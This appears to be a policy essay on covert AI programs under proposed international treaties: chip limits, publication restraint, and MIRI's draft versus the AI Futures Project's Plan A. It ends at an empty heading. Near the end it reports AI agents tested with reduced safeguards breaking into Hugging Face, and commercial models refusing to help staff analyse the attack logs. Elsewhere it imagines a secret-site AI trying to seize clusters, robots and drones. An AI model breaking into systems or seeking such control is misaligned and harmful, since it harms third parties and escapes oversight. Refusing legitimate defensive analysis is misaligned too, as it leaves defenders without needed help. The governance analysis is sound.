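# How far hidden AI programs can rely on published research and open-weight models

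## What a hidden AI program gives up and what it can still take from the public

A covert AI program is AI development that a state or an organisation hides from the other parties to an agreement forbidding or limiting such work. No such agreement is in force yet. Several groups have proposed one, mostly because they fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of mental work, and they have all had to plan for a signatory that cheats. That signatory's prospects depend on how many chips it can hide and on the papers, code and finished models that other people put on the internet for anyone to use, which chip inspections do not restrict.

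*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. It would also require owners to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a facility that inspectors monitor. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is hardware with the processing performance of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares 16 of them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Suppose a government that owns 5 million H100e signs a similar treaty. It declares 98.5 per cent of them and lets the inspectors in, but keeps the other 75,000 running in an undeclared building.

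Both figures are plausible. The share comes from *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander's account of a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which leaves 1.5 per cent for a cheat. As for the size of the site, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce such agreements, concludes that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if their owners actively conceal them.

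A government could also cheat by running forbidden work on chips it has declared, a problem that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats separately. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects a cheating government to be tempted to test ideas at the secret site and then do the large training run on a declared cluster. Inspectors who review the training code on declared clusters might notice methods that nobody had seen before. If they do this well, the hidden program has to rely mostly on its own chips.

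### What secrecy costs

Those chips may be nearly all the program ever gets, since under a treaty like MIRI's the other parties track new chips from the factory onwards. Qualified researchers are also scarce. Scher estimates that thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of researchers matter to frontier AI development, few enough that inspectors could interview many of them and colleagues might wonder where someone went. Every recruit could also become a whistleblower. The program can hardly call in an outside specialist when a cluster keeps failing, or sell a product and learn from customers' complaints.

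A hidden program that cuts itself off from outside colleagues also loses much of their *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that practitioners have but written accounts leave out. An engineer who has worked on twenty large training runs may recognise at a glance which fluctuations in the training curves are harmless, but would not think to write a paper about it.

The *covert penalty* is the time or capability that a program loses because it must stay hidden. If a government could reach some goal in four years by working openly but needs nine in hiding, the penalty is five years. The baseline is the same government's open effort, which could buy chips and hire freely. Comparing the hidden program with the world's leading company gives a different number, because the government might have trailed that company even if it had worked openly.

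A hidden program's staff can still *free-ride*, which means using what others publish or release while contributing nothing back. For example, they might download a public library of training code, fix a fault in it, and send the fix to nobody. They share nothing because publishing anything might give the program away, but secrecy does not make it much harder to read what others publish.

### Which inputs copy for free

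Scher names compute, data and algorithms as the primary drivers of AI progress. Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform while they train or run a model. Data is the material a model trains on, from scraped web pages to programming exercises that a computer can mark. People in the field use "algorithms" loosely to mean all the methods involved, such as the layout of the network and the rule that adjusts it during training.

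Of these, only compute is hard to copy. A chip sits in one building and does one lot of work at a time, so while one laboratory is using it, no other laboratory can. Algorithms and data are information, and a second copy costs roughly the price of the disk it is stored on. This is a large part of why Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) single out compute as a particularly effective place for governments to intervene.

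Companies keep many of their methods and much of their data private, and a hidden program can get these only if they leak, however easy they may be to copy. Methods leak more easily than models. RAND, the American policy research institute, points out that a developer can keep a model's files on a few secured servers, whereas an insight about training is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen.

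A hidden AI program can use finished models that others have released. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces, and a person who has them can run the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not its data and training code are public. A hospital, for example, might run one on its own machines without knowing what text its developer trained it on. Training takes an enormous amount of computation, but the weights can be copied like any other file, so a hidden program that downloads them benefits from chip time that somebody else paid for. Limiting the program's own chips doesn't remove that benefit. The program still needs chips to run the model, though far fewer than training required.

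The *open frontier* is the capability of the best open-weight models at a given date. If the best downloadable model completes half of a set of programming tasks, the open frontier on that set is one half. The *closed frontier* is the capability of the best models from any declared developer. Outsiders cannot download most of these models. If the best one is available only through its developer's website and completes four-fifths of the same tasks, the closed frontier is four-fifths.

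*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, and it can partly close the gap between the two. A team might collect a hundred thousand worked solutions from a company's model and train its own smaller model to produce similar ones. Distillation usually happens during *post-training*, which is training applied to a finished base model to make it more capable or useful. Unlike reading papers, distillation could draw attention to a hidden program, because the company can see the questions sent to its model and may wonder who is asking.

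The last pair of terms says how ideas and chips combine. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that yields the same capability from less computation: a training run that took nine days on a given cluster takes three days on that cluster a year later. A threefold yearly gain of this size is the historical trend that Scher and colleagues use in arguing for their draft. *Effective compute* is computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used on it:

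effective compute = computation × efficiency of methods

So a program that doubles its chips and triples the efficiency of its methods has six times the effective compute it had before.

In the invented case, the first factor is fixed or nearly fixed at 75,000 H100e, so any growth has to come from better methods. If the threefold trend continued in public and all of it worked at the hidden site, then after one year those chips would do what 225,000 would have done with the old methods, without any contribution from the program's own researchers. But the program might not get the full benefit. Some improvements are *scale-dependent methods*, which help little in small training runs and more in large ones, so a program with few chips would gain less from them. It might also lack the tacit knowledge to make a published method work at all.

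### The stock and the flow

A hidden program can draw on the *stock* of research and models already public when the parties sign a treaty, and on the *flow* of whatever people release afterward. Governments can slow the flow, but they cannot recall the stock, because copies of it sit on disks in nearly every country. If the parties agree in January to stop publishing a certain kind of training method, a hidden program still has every such method published before then.

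*Publication restraint* is an agreed decision to withhold some research results, code, data or model weights from the public. It limits only new releases, so its effect starts at nothing and grows over the months. At first, the hidden program is missing only a few weeks of other people's work. The start date also matters, because each year without restraint permanently adds another year's releases to the public stock.

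Published research and open-weight models do not wear out. A recipe that trains a certain model today will train the same model in ten years, provided that somebody still has suitable chips. These materials become outdated only as newer work surpasses them, so under a treaty that really stops frontier research, they stay close to the state of the art for as long as everyone complies.

The parties to a treaty could also restrict open weights and published research separately, just as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists security for model weights and security for algorithmic secrets as separate research problems. They might let researchers publish papers while forbidding the release of weights. They might also forbid some of the research itself, so that there is less to publish or leak.

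None of this stops the hidden program's own researchers from developing ideas. Scher judges that securing algorithms and data would delay secret projects at first but would give no continuing assurance that they had not advanced. Withheld ideas can leak, and people working in secret can arrive at them independently. The length of the delay from a reduced flow depends on how fast the program could replace what it no longer receives.

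### Two ways of counting the years

People who disagree about openness are sometimes answering different questions about how far behind a hidden AI program is. One is how many years the program trails the frontier, which keeps moving. The other is how many years it needs to reach a fixed dangerous capability, such as the ability to automate AI research, regardless of where the frontier is by then. The covert penalty is the number of years that hiding adds to either number.

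The lag matters most to a government that worries about relative power, because a secret military model is less alarming if everyone else can use declared models that are several years better. People who fear that a certain kind of system would be catastrophic whoever controlled it, or if nobody did, care most about the time to a fixed capability, and better declared models do little to reassure them. Alexander asks how long the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips would need to set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI improves AI, and this is mainly a question about the time to a fixed capability.

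*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a leading country and a follower, divides the follower's progress into its own research and *diffusion*, the knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion is proportional to the gap between them, so a follower far behind has a lot to learn from others, one close behind has little, and one that has drawn level must rely on its own research. Gan's follower is an entire national effort with a growing supply of computing power, so the paper's illustrative numbers don't apply to a hidden program, but the mechanism plausibly does. If so, published research can keep a hidden program from falling far behind but is much less useful for getting ahead.

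If a capability becomes dangerous at a fixed level, how far public work can take a hidden program depends on how that level compares with public knowledge. If published methods and open-weight models already support that level, these free inputs could provide most of what the program needs, and its main remaining obstacle would be its shortage of chips. If the level is well beyond anything public, the program still gets a higher starting point and better tools for free, but its own small staff must develop the rest.

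How far a hidden program trails the frontier and how long it needs to reach a dangerous capability can move in opposite directions. If declared developers speed up and publish everything, a hidden program with few chips might absorb only part of the research and fall further behind each year, while still reaching the danger point sooner than it would have without the new papers. If everyone else stops, the program may get closer to the frontier but need longer to reach a capability beyond it, since nobody is publishing the next steps.

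Gan defines *calendar lag* as the time since the leader had the follower's current capabilities. If both sides paused for five years, this lag would grow by five years even though the capability gap stayed the same. Gan therefore also uses *catch-up time*, the number of months the leader could halt and still remain ahead. In Gan's basic case, catch-up time is longer than the lag at the start of the halt, because diffusion diminishes as the follower gets closer to the leader.

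### Where opinion divides

MIRI's researchers argue that a treaty has to restrict research as well as chips, because ideas can't be taken back once they spread, and each improvement makes a hidden cluster more useful. The AI Futures Project, whose plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026), prefers *total research transparency*, in which everyone can see all AI research but model weights stay secured. It accepts giving hidden programs some help because the public would get better oversight. Others argue that withholding research mainly slows academics, small companies and poorer countries, while a determined state steals or rediscovers what it needs.

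## The case for restricting research: ideas spread and cannot be recalled

Scher and colleagues at MIRI call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea, but they propose it because they think chip limits would fail without it. Every improvement in training methods lowers the amount of computation needed to build a dangerous AI, so a hidden cluster that was too small to matter when the parties signed the agreement could become large enough without adding chips. Nobody can recall a published method, so on this view the parties have to stop new ones from appearing.

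### What the chip limits achieve on their own

The draft treaty caps new training runs at 10^24 operations, about a third of the 3 × 10^24 that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who may examine all the code and training data. Smaller runs need no permission. Further training of AIs that existed before the treaty has a separate limit of 10^23. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and the weights of many such models will be public when a treaty starts. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running these models, but they think governments could prevent large modifications.

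The 16-H100e limit on unmonitored clusters fits these numbers. Sixteen H100s running efficiently take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Somebody with a small legal cluster can do modest experiments, but a forbidden run would take too long to be practical.

The hidden site of 75,000 H100e in the invented case, by contrast, would pass 10^24 operations in under four hours at the same efficiency. A government that hides a site of that size has escaped the treaty's limits on training altogether, and what it can build then depends largely on how good its methods are.

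MIRI expects some chips to escape. In its reply to people who think countries would simply cheat, it guesses 10,000 to 500,000 H100e but admits that nobody knows. It also expects the number to fall over time, because chips burn out and the hidden program would struggle to replace them. But chips would have to fail very quickly to offset better methods. If methods improved threefold every year, two-thirds of the hidden chips would have to fail every year to keep effective compute constant.

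### How the target shrinks

For inspectors, the same trend means that the clusters they need to find keep getting smaller. Scher and colleagues think that a cluster of 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one of 10,000 is probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to become quite difficult. Suppose that training a dangerous AI takes a cluster of 100,000 H100e on the day the parties sign, and that methods then improve threefold every year:

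| Years after signing | Cluster needed (H100e) | Prospects of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | Easy |
| 2 | 11,000 | Probably fairly easy |
| 4 | 1,200 | Unclear |
| 7 | 46 | Quite difficult |
| 8 | 15 | Small enough to keep legally without monitoring |

The starting figure is invented. The threefold rate might not last, since developers achieved it while adding chips every year, which a treaty would stop. If methods improved half as fast, the decline in the table would take sixteen years. That is still short for a treaty that may have to last for decades, as Scher and colleagues think theirs might. Eventually ordinary home computers would be enough to train something dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

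A steady decline would give the parties time to lower their limits, but a sudden improvement might not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That is about two years of ordinary progress. If something similar appeared two years after signing, the cluster in the table would shrink from 11,000 H100e to about 1,500 before inspectors had changed anything. Scher and colleagues also worry that kinds of AI outside current machine learning might need far fewer chips from the start. Present systems need much more data than a person does to learn the same thing, and they take this as a sign that much more efficient methods exist.

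Based on its reading of the early evidence, MIRI thinks the proposed chip limits would block only about a third of research innovations. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, but they developed the other innovations on small clusters.

### What the draft forbids

The research restrictions cover new training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They also cover improvements to AI chips and chip manufacturing, and ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, which would make it harder to detect. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

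Under the draft, an international office called the Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes. *Controlled* research could continue as long as governments monitored it and let the office review it. *Prohibited* research, the most dangerous class, would have to stop altogether, which goes well beyond restricting publication. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Scher's later paper calls this class "banned".

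Most known methods would remain in use, but fewer new ones would become public. Inspectors would keep a list of approved techniques for training runs above 10^22 operations, and MIRI would include all the major known methods by default. Inspectors would also use the list to check declared training runs for unfamiliar methods.

MIRI admits that it does not yet have a good working definition of restricted research. This is a serious gap, because researchers need to know whether an experiment is legal before they start it. In an emergency, the draft lets the head of its technical body immediately change what counts as restricted for thirty days, after which the governments on its executive council must approve the change. That would help if somebody spotted a line of research early, but it would do little about a paper that thousands of people had already downloaded.

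### How much research a ban would stop

Scher estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to about 1 to 10 per cent of its former level if governments made it a crime. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is. He expects a large drop because most people and companies obey the law, investors avoid illegal businesses, and the work would carry a stigma. MIRI also thinks progress depends on relatively few people. Its gut estimate is that if the top 500 researchers stopped, progress in frontier methods would drop to perhaps a third of its current rate.

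If progress fell in proportion to effort, a drop to 10 per cent of current effort would mean that methods took ten years, instead of one, to become three times as efficient. The hidden 75,000 H100e would then gain as much from a decade of outside research as they would otherwise have gained in a year. Progress would probably fall by less than effort, though, because the researchers who carried on could choose the most promising ideas first.

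The remaining few per cent would also include the people the treaty most needs to stop. The threat of prison might easily persuade an academic to change fields, but it matters much less to a researcher whose government has ordered the work and will protect everyone involved. A ban therefore hinders a state's hidden program mainly by reducing what its staff can read. It has less effect on the staff's own research, which is left to whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to expose.

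Scher thinks that by the time any agreement takes effect, AI systems will probably do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it. Laws and stigma would not deter them, and a hidden program with a capable enough system would need chips but hardly any human experts. An estimate based on how people respond to criminal law would then be of little use in predicting how fast the program could advance.

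### Research in countries that stay out

A treaty also has to deal with countries that never sign it. MIRI warns in a post that these countries could keep studying algorithms and chip design, and so shrink the cluster a dangerous project needs. In the extreme case, this would cancel the advantage that members get from controlling the chips, although MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years of research to get that far.

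An outsider's research could help a hidden program inside a member state much sooner. If a university in a non-member country publishes a better training method, the program's researchers can read it the same day, even if every member has stopped publishing. Members might also cheat by moving their forbidden research to a country where no inspectors go. Because frontier researchers are so scarce, even a few who emigrate could make a large difference to a weak program.

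The draft tries to close these routes by applying its rules to people as well as places. A citizen of a member state could not legally fund, supervise or teach prohibited research anywhere in the world. The rules also cover work split between countries, such as when a company in one country hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third. MIRI wants governments to discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to such countries, and to pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive to recruit. None of this binds a foreign scientist who has never worked in a member state. To stop that scientist from publishing, the members would have to persuade or pressure his or her government.

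### The fear of a much more efficient method

Scher and colleagues worry mostly about a measurable trend. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends the more alarming view that a small team could build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computation.

Most people who work on AI safety and governance expect superintelligence to grow out of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which need enormous computing clusters to train. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that this group makes up more than 95 per cent of the field. He instead expects superintelligence to come from a very different kind of AI that works more like a brain. He thinks researchers who experiment with toy models and post their results online are leading the work towards it, and that once they have found and published the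 new approach, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch.

One reader made this argument against the AI Futures Project in the online discussion of its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The reader thinks that researchers will probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that limits on giant clusters would then do little good. The reader concludes that governments should restrict teaching and publishing about advanced learning methods, and points out that Google published the transformer and that two of its main rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, built their success on it.

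The history of other technologies only weakly supports this fear. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rather rarely make a sudden leap that people could have made many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat, and neither is much evidence about learning algorithms. In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one participant adds that new designs that need far less computation than frontier ones have been uncommon in AI too. That participant would worry more if somebody could show that a treaty would increase the effort or resources going into such discoveries.

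*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* offers a partial answer. It argues that language models have paid for a huge accumulation of chips, and that researchers with access to those chips might discover something dangerous at an unpredictable time. The world is therefore more vulnerable to a lucky discovery than it was ten years ago, even if the discovery is no more likely in any given month. But this is mainly an argument for having fewer chips, and it would apply even if nobody published anything.

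If Byrnes is right, searching for hidden clusters would achieve little, because almost any cluster would be big enough. A hidden program would also gain much more from reading published research than from running its own experiments, since thousands of outside researchers are far more likely than its small staff to find the method first. That would make a strong case for restricting public research, but it would also make the restriction much harder to write, because nobody can say in advance which toy experiment will matter. Scher and colleagues leave room to add brain-inspired AI and the mapping of neural connections to the restricted list if those fields seem likely to lead to superintelligence, but the important paper may already be public by then.

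### When both governments learn the method

The commenter on *AI 2040* opposes keeping American research secret from China, because that would push Beijing to invest more in its own. Under this proposal, Chinese officials and researchers would always be present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, but the research would be kept secret from the public.

Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, objected that this would give the method to the two governments best able to misuse it. If a laboratory in California discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, the American government would learn of it, and so would the Chinese inspectors in the building. Each government can probably hide more chips than any private group, and each could then run the method in secret. Finnveden thought the deal might survive if both were so afraid of losing control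 of the AI that neither would run it, even knowing that the other could do so unnoticed. That would require much stronger conviction than agreeing to the treaty did.

The same problem arises in MIRI's draft. Every member sends a representative to the Research Controls division, which also receives reports of dangerous discoveries made by accident. Reporting a discovery so that it can be contained could therefore reveal it to every member government. The research ban reduces this risk by making such discoveries less likely, but it does not help once somebody has made one.

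In reply, the commenter accepted most of this and said that the main benefit of restriction is delay. The commenter thought it would be better for only Washington and Beijing to have the method than for everyone to have it, but would still put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 per cent in that case. Restriction could postpone the discovery and give people longer to find a way out, though the commenter could not say what that might be. The length of the delay depends on how many people keep looking for the method after the ban, and there is little information about that beyond Scher's speculative 1 to 10 per cent.

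## The case for open research under chip limits: AI 2040's Plan A

The AI Futures Project agrees with MIRI that nobody can take back a method once it has spread, but it doubts that governments could keep the method secret in the first place. It would let everyone read the research, slow the discovery of new methods, and rely mainly on controlling chips. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the American and Chinese governments adopt this policy together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the policy Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

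In the scenario, the two governments move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can audit, and they cap the capability of new models. In *Introducing Plan A*, they raise the cap together until the mid-2030s, when models are about as good as the best human experts. They then hold it there and use the models to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. A hidden program threatens this schedule because it would not wait for the others. Its staff could read everything, so the plan works only if they would still need longer than the rest of the world takes to finish.

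### What everyone could read

Under total research transparency, technology companies would still own and run their research data centres, while American and Chinese auditors made sure that the machines logged all the work. The model weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive items would go into a sealed store that not even the company's own researchers could look at. The code, the instructions given to AIs and the AIs' written reasoning would go into a second store, from which anyone could request material. A public database would hold a copy of everything that left the data centres. Anyone could also buy computing time in them and run experiments on the same terms as the company's staff. A university group in Nairobi or the staff of a hidden program could therefore study the training code of the newest American model.

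Customers would use separate data centres that run only approved models. Anyone could send in questions, but the answers would have to be verified before leaving the data centre. The project wants these limits because stolen weights would greatly speed up a hidden program.

The research sites would also limit all outgoing traffic to about one megabyte per second. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, could be copied out in twelve days if the channel carried nothing else. Alexander writes that copying a model's weights would take decades, which seems optimistic. The limit would work much better if a thief could use only a small fraction of the channel, or if future models were hundreds of times larger.

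### Growing by chips instead of ideas

Plan A's main safeguard is to give hidden programs fewer new methods to read about. Governments would steer AI companies to improve their models mostly by using more chips.

Declared developers could get ten times as much effective compute for their next model by using ten times as many chips, which would not help a hidden program. If they instead found and published methods that were ten times as efficient, the hidden program might become ten times as strong with the chips it already had. Another advantage of adding chips is that, if the deal broke down, each side could destroy or disable the hardware that the other had added since signing, for example with kill switches installed in advance.

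Developers would still make some progress in methods, and the project thinks they probably have to, since research on making AI safe tends to produce such progress as a side effect. It therefore distinguishes methods by how easily they spread. A short paper can describe a new architecture (the layout of the network) or a better optimiser (the rule that adjusts the network during training). A large library of training environments is harder to copy because it may contain a huge number of automatically marked practice tasks, and somebody has to copy or rebuild them all. Hardware-software co-design fits a method closely to a particular chip, so it may be of little use to a program with different chips. Methods that depend on scale are also hard to adopt for a hidden program that cannot do large training runs. The project wants regulators to push companies towards these harder-to-copy kinds of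 progress where they can.

This would not help with a completely new approach to AI. The project says such a discovery would go straight to any hidden program.

### What secrecy would save

The project compared its proposal with two more secretive ones and guessed how much progress in methods would leak to hidden programs under each.

| Arrangement | What leaves the research site | Share of progress that leaks |
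|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some data | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports, and researchers who go home | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Finished models sent to secure data centres | 14% |

The project calls these estimates very rough and would like security experts to improve them. If the estimates are about right, ordinary secrecy would achieve surprisingly little. Filtered transparency keeps the public out, but researchers can memorise a good idea and auditors will probably report it to their governments. A third of the progress stays inside even under total transparency, because much of it consists of large datasets and similar material.

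Reducing the leak to 14 per cent would require researchers and auditors to live at the site, unable to leave or communicate with anyone outside. The public would then have to trust a few auditors it could not question. AI 2040 argues that these drawbacks outweigh the benefit of a smaller leak.

### Ten years for one year's work

The project also estimated how much AI computing power China could secretly keep without giving unambiguous evidence of cheating, if it started diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States enforced Plan A competently. The project's 80 per cent confidence range is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's total. Alexander's 1.5 per cent is just above that range.

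One branch of the scenario follows a secret Chinese program with about 500,000 H100e. That is nearly seven times as many as the hidden site has in the invented case, and it is at the top of the range MIRI guessed. At the start of 2029 in the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e, and about half of them are used for AI research and development.

Recent smuggling suggests that half a million is a plausible figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls, with a median estimate of 660,000. These chips are a particular problem for a plan that traces hardware through manufacturers' customer records, because smuggling makes those records false or incomplete. But smuggling a chip is easier than running it for ten years while inspectors and spies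 look for it, and chips bought by 2025 would be old by the time a treaty began.

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader questioned why the secret program advances so slowly. By this reader's count, it reaches the level of top human experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. The pause begins in early 2030, and in the branch where nobody pauses, superintelligence arrives in 2031. The reader asked why a program that can read virtually every new idea would need more than ten years to do one year's work. The reader added that China would hardly accept a pause that froze it a year behind the United States, so the program might start close to the frontier.

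The AI Futures Project replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and that the secret program has very little of it. The program has 500,000 H100e, while declared research has 100 million. If methods never improved, the secret chips would need 200 years to do as much computing as the declared ones do in one.

Better methods would greatly shorten this time. If the program could use published methods that tripled efficiency every year, its chips would get through the equivalent work in about five years. If efficiency took two years to triple, the work would take about eight and a half years, and if it took four, nearly fifteen. These figures come from a rough calculation, not the project's model. The calculation leaves out the program's own discoveries and the chips that wear out, and it assumes that methods stand still during the year of open racing, when they would improve quickly.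 Still, the plan's ten-year margin seems to depend heavily on slowing public research, and it could be about half as long if publication continued at the historical pace.

The project's reply is weaker on the starting point, because a program that already has a model close to the frontier may have less work left to do than a comparison of chips suggests. The project also expects, with less confidence, that inspectors would very likely detect a program of this size. It thinks that by 2040, lie detectors and better ways of checking data centres would give the parties great confidence that no hidden program existed. Elsewhere in the discussion, it gives such lie detectors about a two-thirds chance of existing in a world like the scenario's.

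*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the project's list of open questions, says that team members had different intuitions about hidden programs and remain substantially uncertain. One reason is the timing of the scenario's deal, which begins about a year before AI can take over the coding work in AI research. The team would worry much more about hidden programs if the deal came after that point, because a party breaking it could then hide AI systems that do research along with the chips.

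### What openness is meant to buy

AI 2040 says the choice of whether to keep research open depends mostly on whether hidden programs or bad regulation is the greater danger, and it treats bad regulation as the greater one. Governments would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which methods to ban, and the people who understand the evidence best now work for the companies the rules would restrict. If everyone could see the evidence, academics and rival companies could find the mistakes.

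Ajeya Cotra makes the fullest case for this in Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI. She works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and had just led a study of the risk that AI companies lose control of their systems. Her team had to send the companies a list of questions and explain in advance how each one related to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people can't read, but it couldn't ask for a full description of how the company trained the model. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they wanted. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the material.

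A friend compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. When the team could talk to outsiders, it heard many considerations it had missed. Cotra thinks total transparency would make the rules far easier to work out and enforce, because outsiders could check whether a company was following a rule without knowing beforehand which facts would matter.

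She also says that with full publication, the world's most powerful companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China. She expects that governments will probably have to settle for a weaker arrangement that relies on independent auditors. Her experience is good evidence that the present arrangement works badly, but it does not show how much of the improvement requires full publication, because auditors with free access to the code could find many flaws without telling the public about them.

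Openness might also weaken the incentive to race. A company now profits from a better method because its competitors don't have it. The project gives the example of building models that reason in numbers instead of readable text. Many researchers agree that readable reasoning helps people supervise AI, but each company has a reason to abandon it in case a competitor does so first. If all research were public, every company could see that the others had not abandoned readable reasoning, and any company that did would have to share the results at once.

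The project also hopes that openness would stop anyone from secretly training an AI to favour its makers, and would help companies in many countries catch up. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, lists avoiding a concentration of power among the plan's main aims.

### Whether governments can slow down ideas

Several commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that openness would discourage research much. One pointed out that being first is valuable even if others soon copy the method. Another cited a podcast in which the interviewer argued that researchers like to publish, and that DeepMind and the early OpenAI had to let them publish in order to hire them. According to this commenter, one of the plan's authors found the argument compelling and agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

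A third participant thought companies might respond by investing in research that nobody else could use without their private data or hardware. That would defeat part of the purpose of publishing, since outsiders would learn less. But such research does not spread easily, so it would help the project keep methods from a hidden program.

One participant doubts that regulators could slow progress by more than a factor of two, and expects the countries most willing to bend the rules to do best. He or she imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a dataset that makes its model more pleasant to use, and academics noticing that the model also seems smarter. In this scenario, the American regulator has 200 staff, who are busy with other complaints, such as those about biased models. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have probably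 copied the method. In the crude sum above, slowing progress by a factor of two leaves the secret program needing about eight and a half years, short of the decade the plan counts on.

New techniques might also work on old models. Another participant objected that total transparency relies on nobody finding and publishing a method that makes existing open-weight models dangerous. If somebody does, a hidden program could skip the full training run, and its shortage of chips would matter less than the comparison with declared developers implies.

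One participant thought that governments should prefer a policy they can change, because the right one is so uncertain, and that if they begin with secrecy they can still publish later. The AI Futures Project itself says it is open to stricter limits on what researchers may tell each other, if there is enough political support and a way to limit the damage to public debate.

### Limiting the supply of chips

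One participant in the discussion preferred a variant called "Plan A*", in which governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips and let research on methods continue, instead of building many new data centres and holding back research. The shortage of chips would slow that research as well. The participant thinks this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Regulators would also have less to do, because they would have to count machines and watch factories but not judge every new idea. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* agrees that a plan of this type would be easier to enforce.

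A hidden program could do well under Plan A* if the research remained public. If scarcity slowed progress on methods by only a third, in line with MIRI's guess about its own chip limits, the crude sum comes to about seven years for 500,000 hidden H100e. The program would also be stronger relative to its rivals than under Plan A, where the declared developers keep adding chips and the hidden site has a shrinking share of the total. Their growth doesn't delay the hidden program in reaching a fixed dangerous capability, but everyone else probably has better AI by then.

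The AI Futures Project used this argument against a more drastic suggestion, that governments destroy many existing chips and the factories that make them. It imagined that by 2040, after such a ban, a hidden program had made its methods ten to a hundred times more efficient than in 2030 and was a few years from automating AI research. In a world that had given up advanced AI, even 100,000 chips might give the program a large advantage. The person who made the suggestion thought Plan A was more dangerous, because a clever AI from a secret site would find huge computing clusters, robots and drones that it could try to take over. Without them, it would have to build its own, and other countries would probably notice. The AI Futures Project thought that destroying the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, and that it was not obvious how a contest with a hidden program would go.

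Tom Davidson objects to the chips that Plan A would accumulate, which he calls "dry tinder". The rules would keep these chips away from research that speeds up AI, but their owners could redirect them quickly if the rules collapsed. The declared clusters would be at least a few hundred times larger than the secret site, so a government that had spent years testing forbidden methods at that site could then apply them on a far greater scale. The project's answer is the agreement to destroy new chips if the deal fails. This would work only if the other side disabled the clusters before their owner could finish a training run or disconnect the kill switches.

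## The case that withholding delays others more than determined states

MIRI and the AI Futures Project both expect a hidden program to slow down if less new research reaches the public, but others doubt this would hold back a capable state for long. Such a state can send spies into a company, put its own scientists on the problem, distil a rival's model through intermediaries, or wait for a developer in another country to release something similar. A hospital's security team or a university in a small country can do almost none of this, so they would go without the best models and methods if these were withheld. On this view, withholding mostly handicaps people who were never going to break a treaty, including those who would defend everyone else against the state's AI.

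In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) describes an incident that fits this argument. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI help to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents, but the commercial models they tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. Commey adds that nobody compared the models under controlled conditions, and that an organisation could keep a vetted model for emergencies without anyone publishing it.

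### Who waits longest

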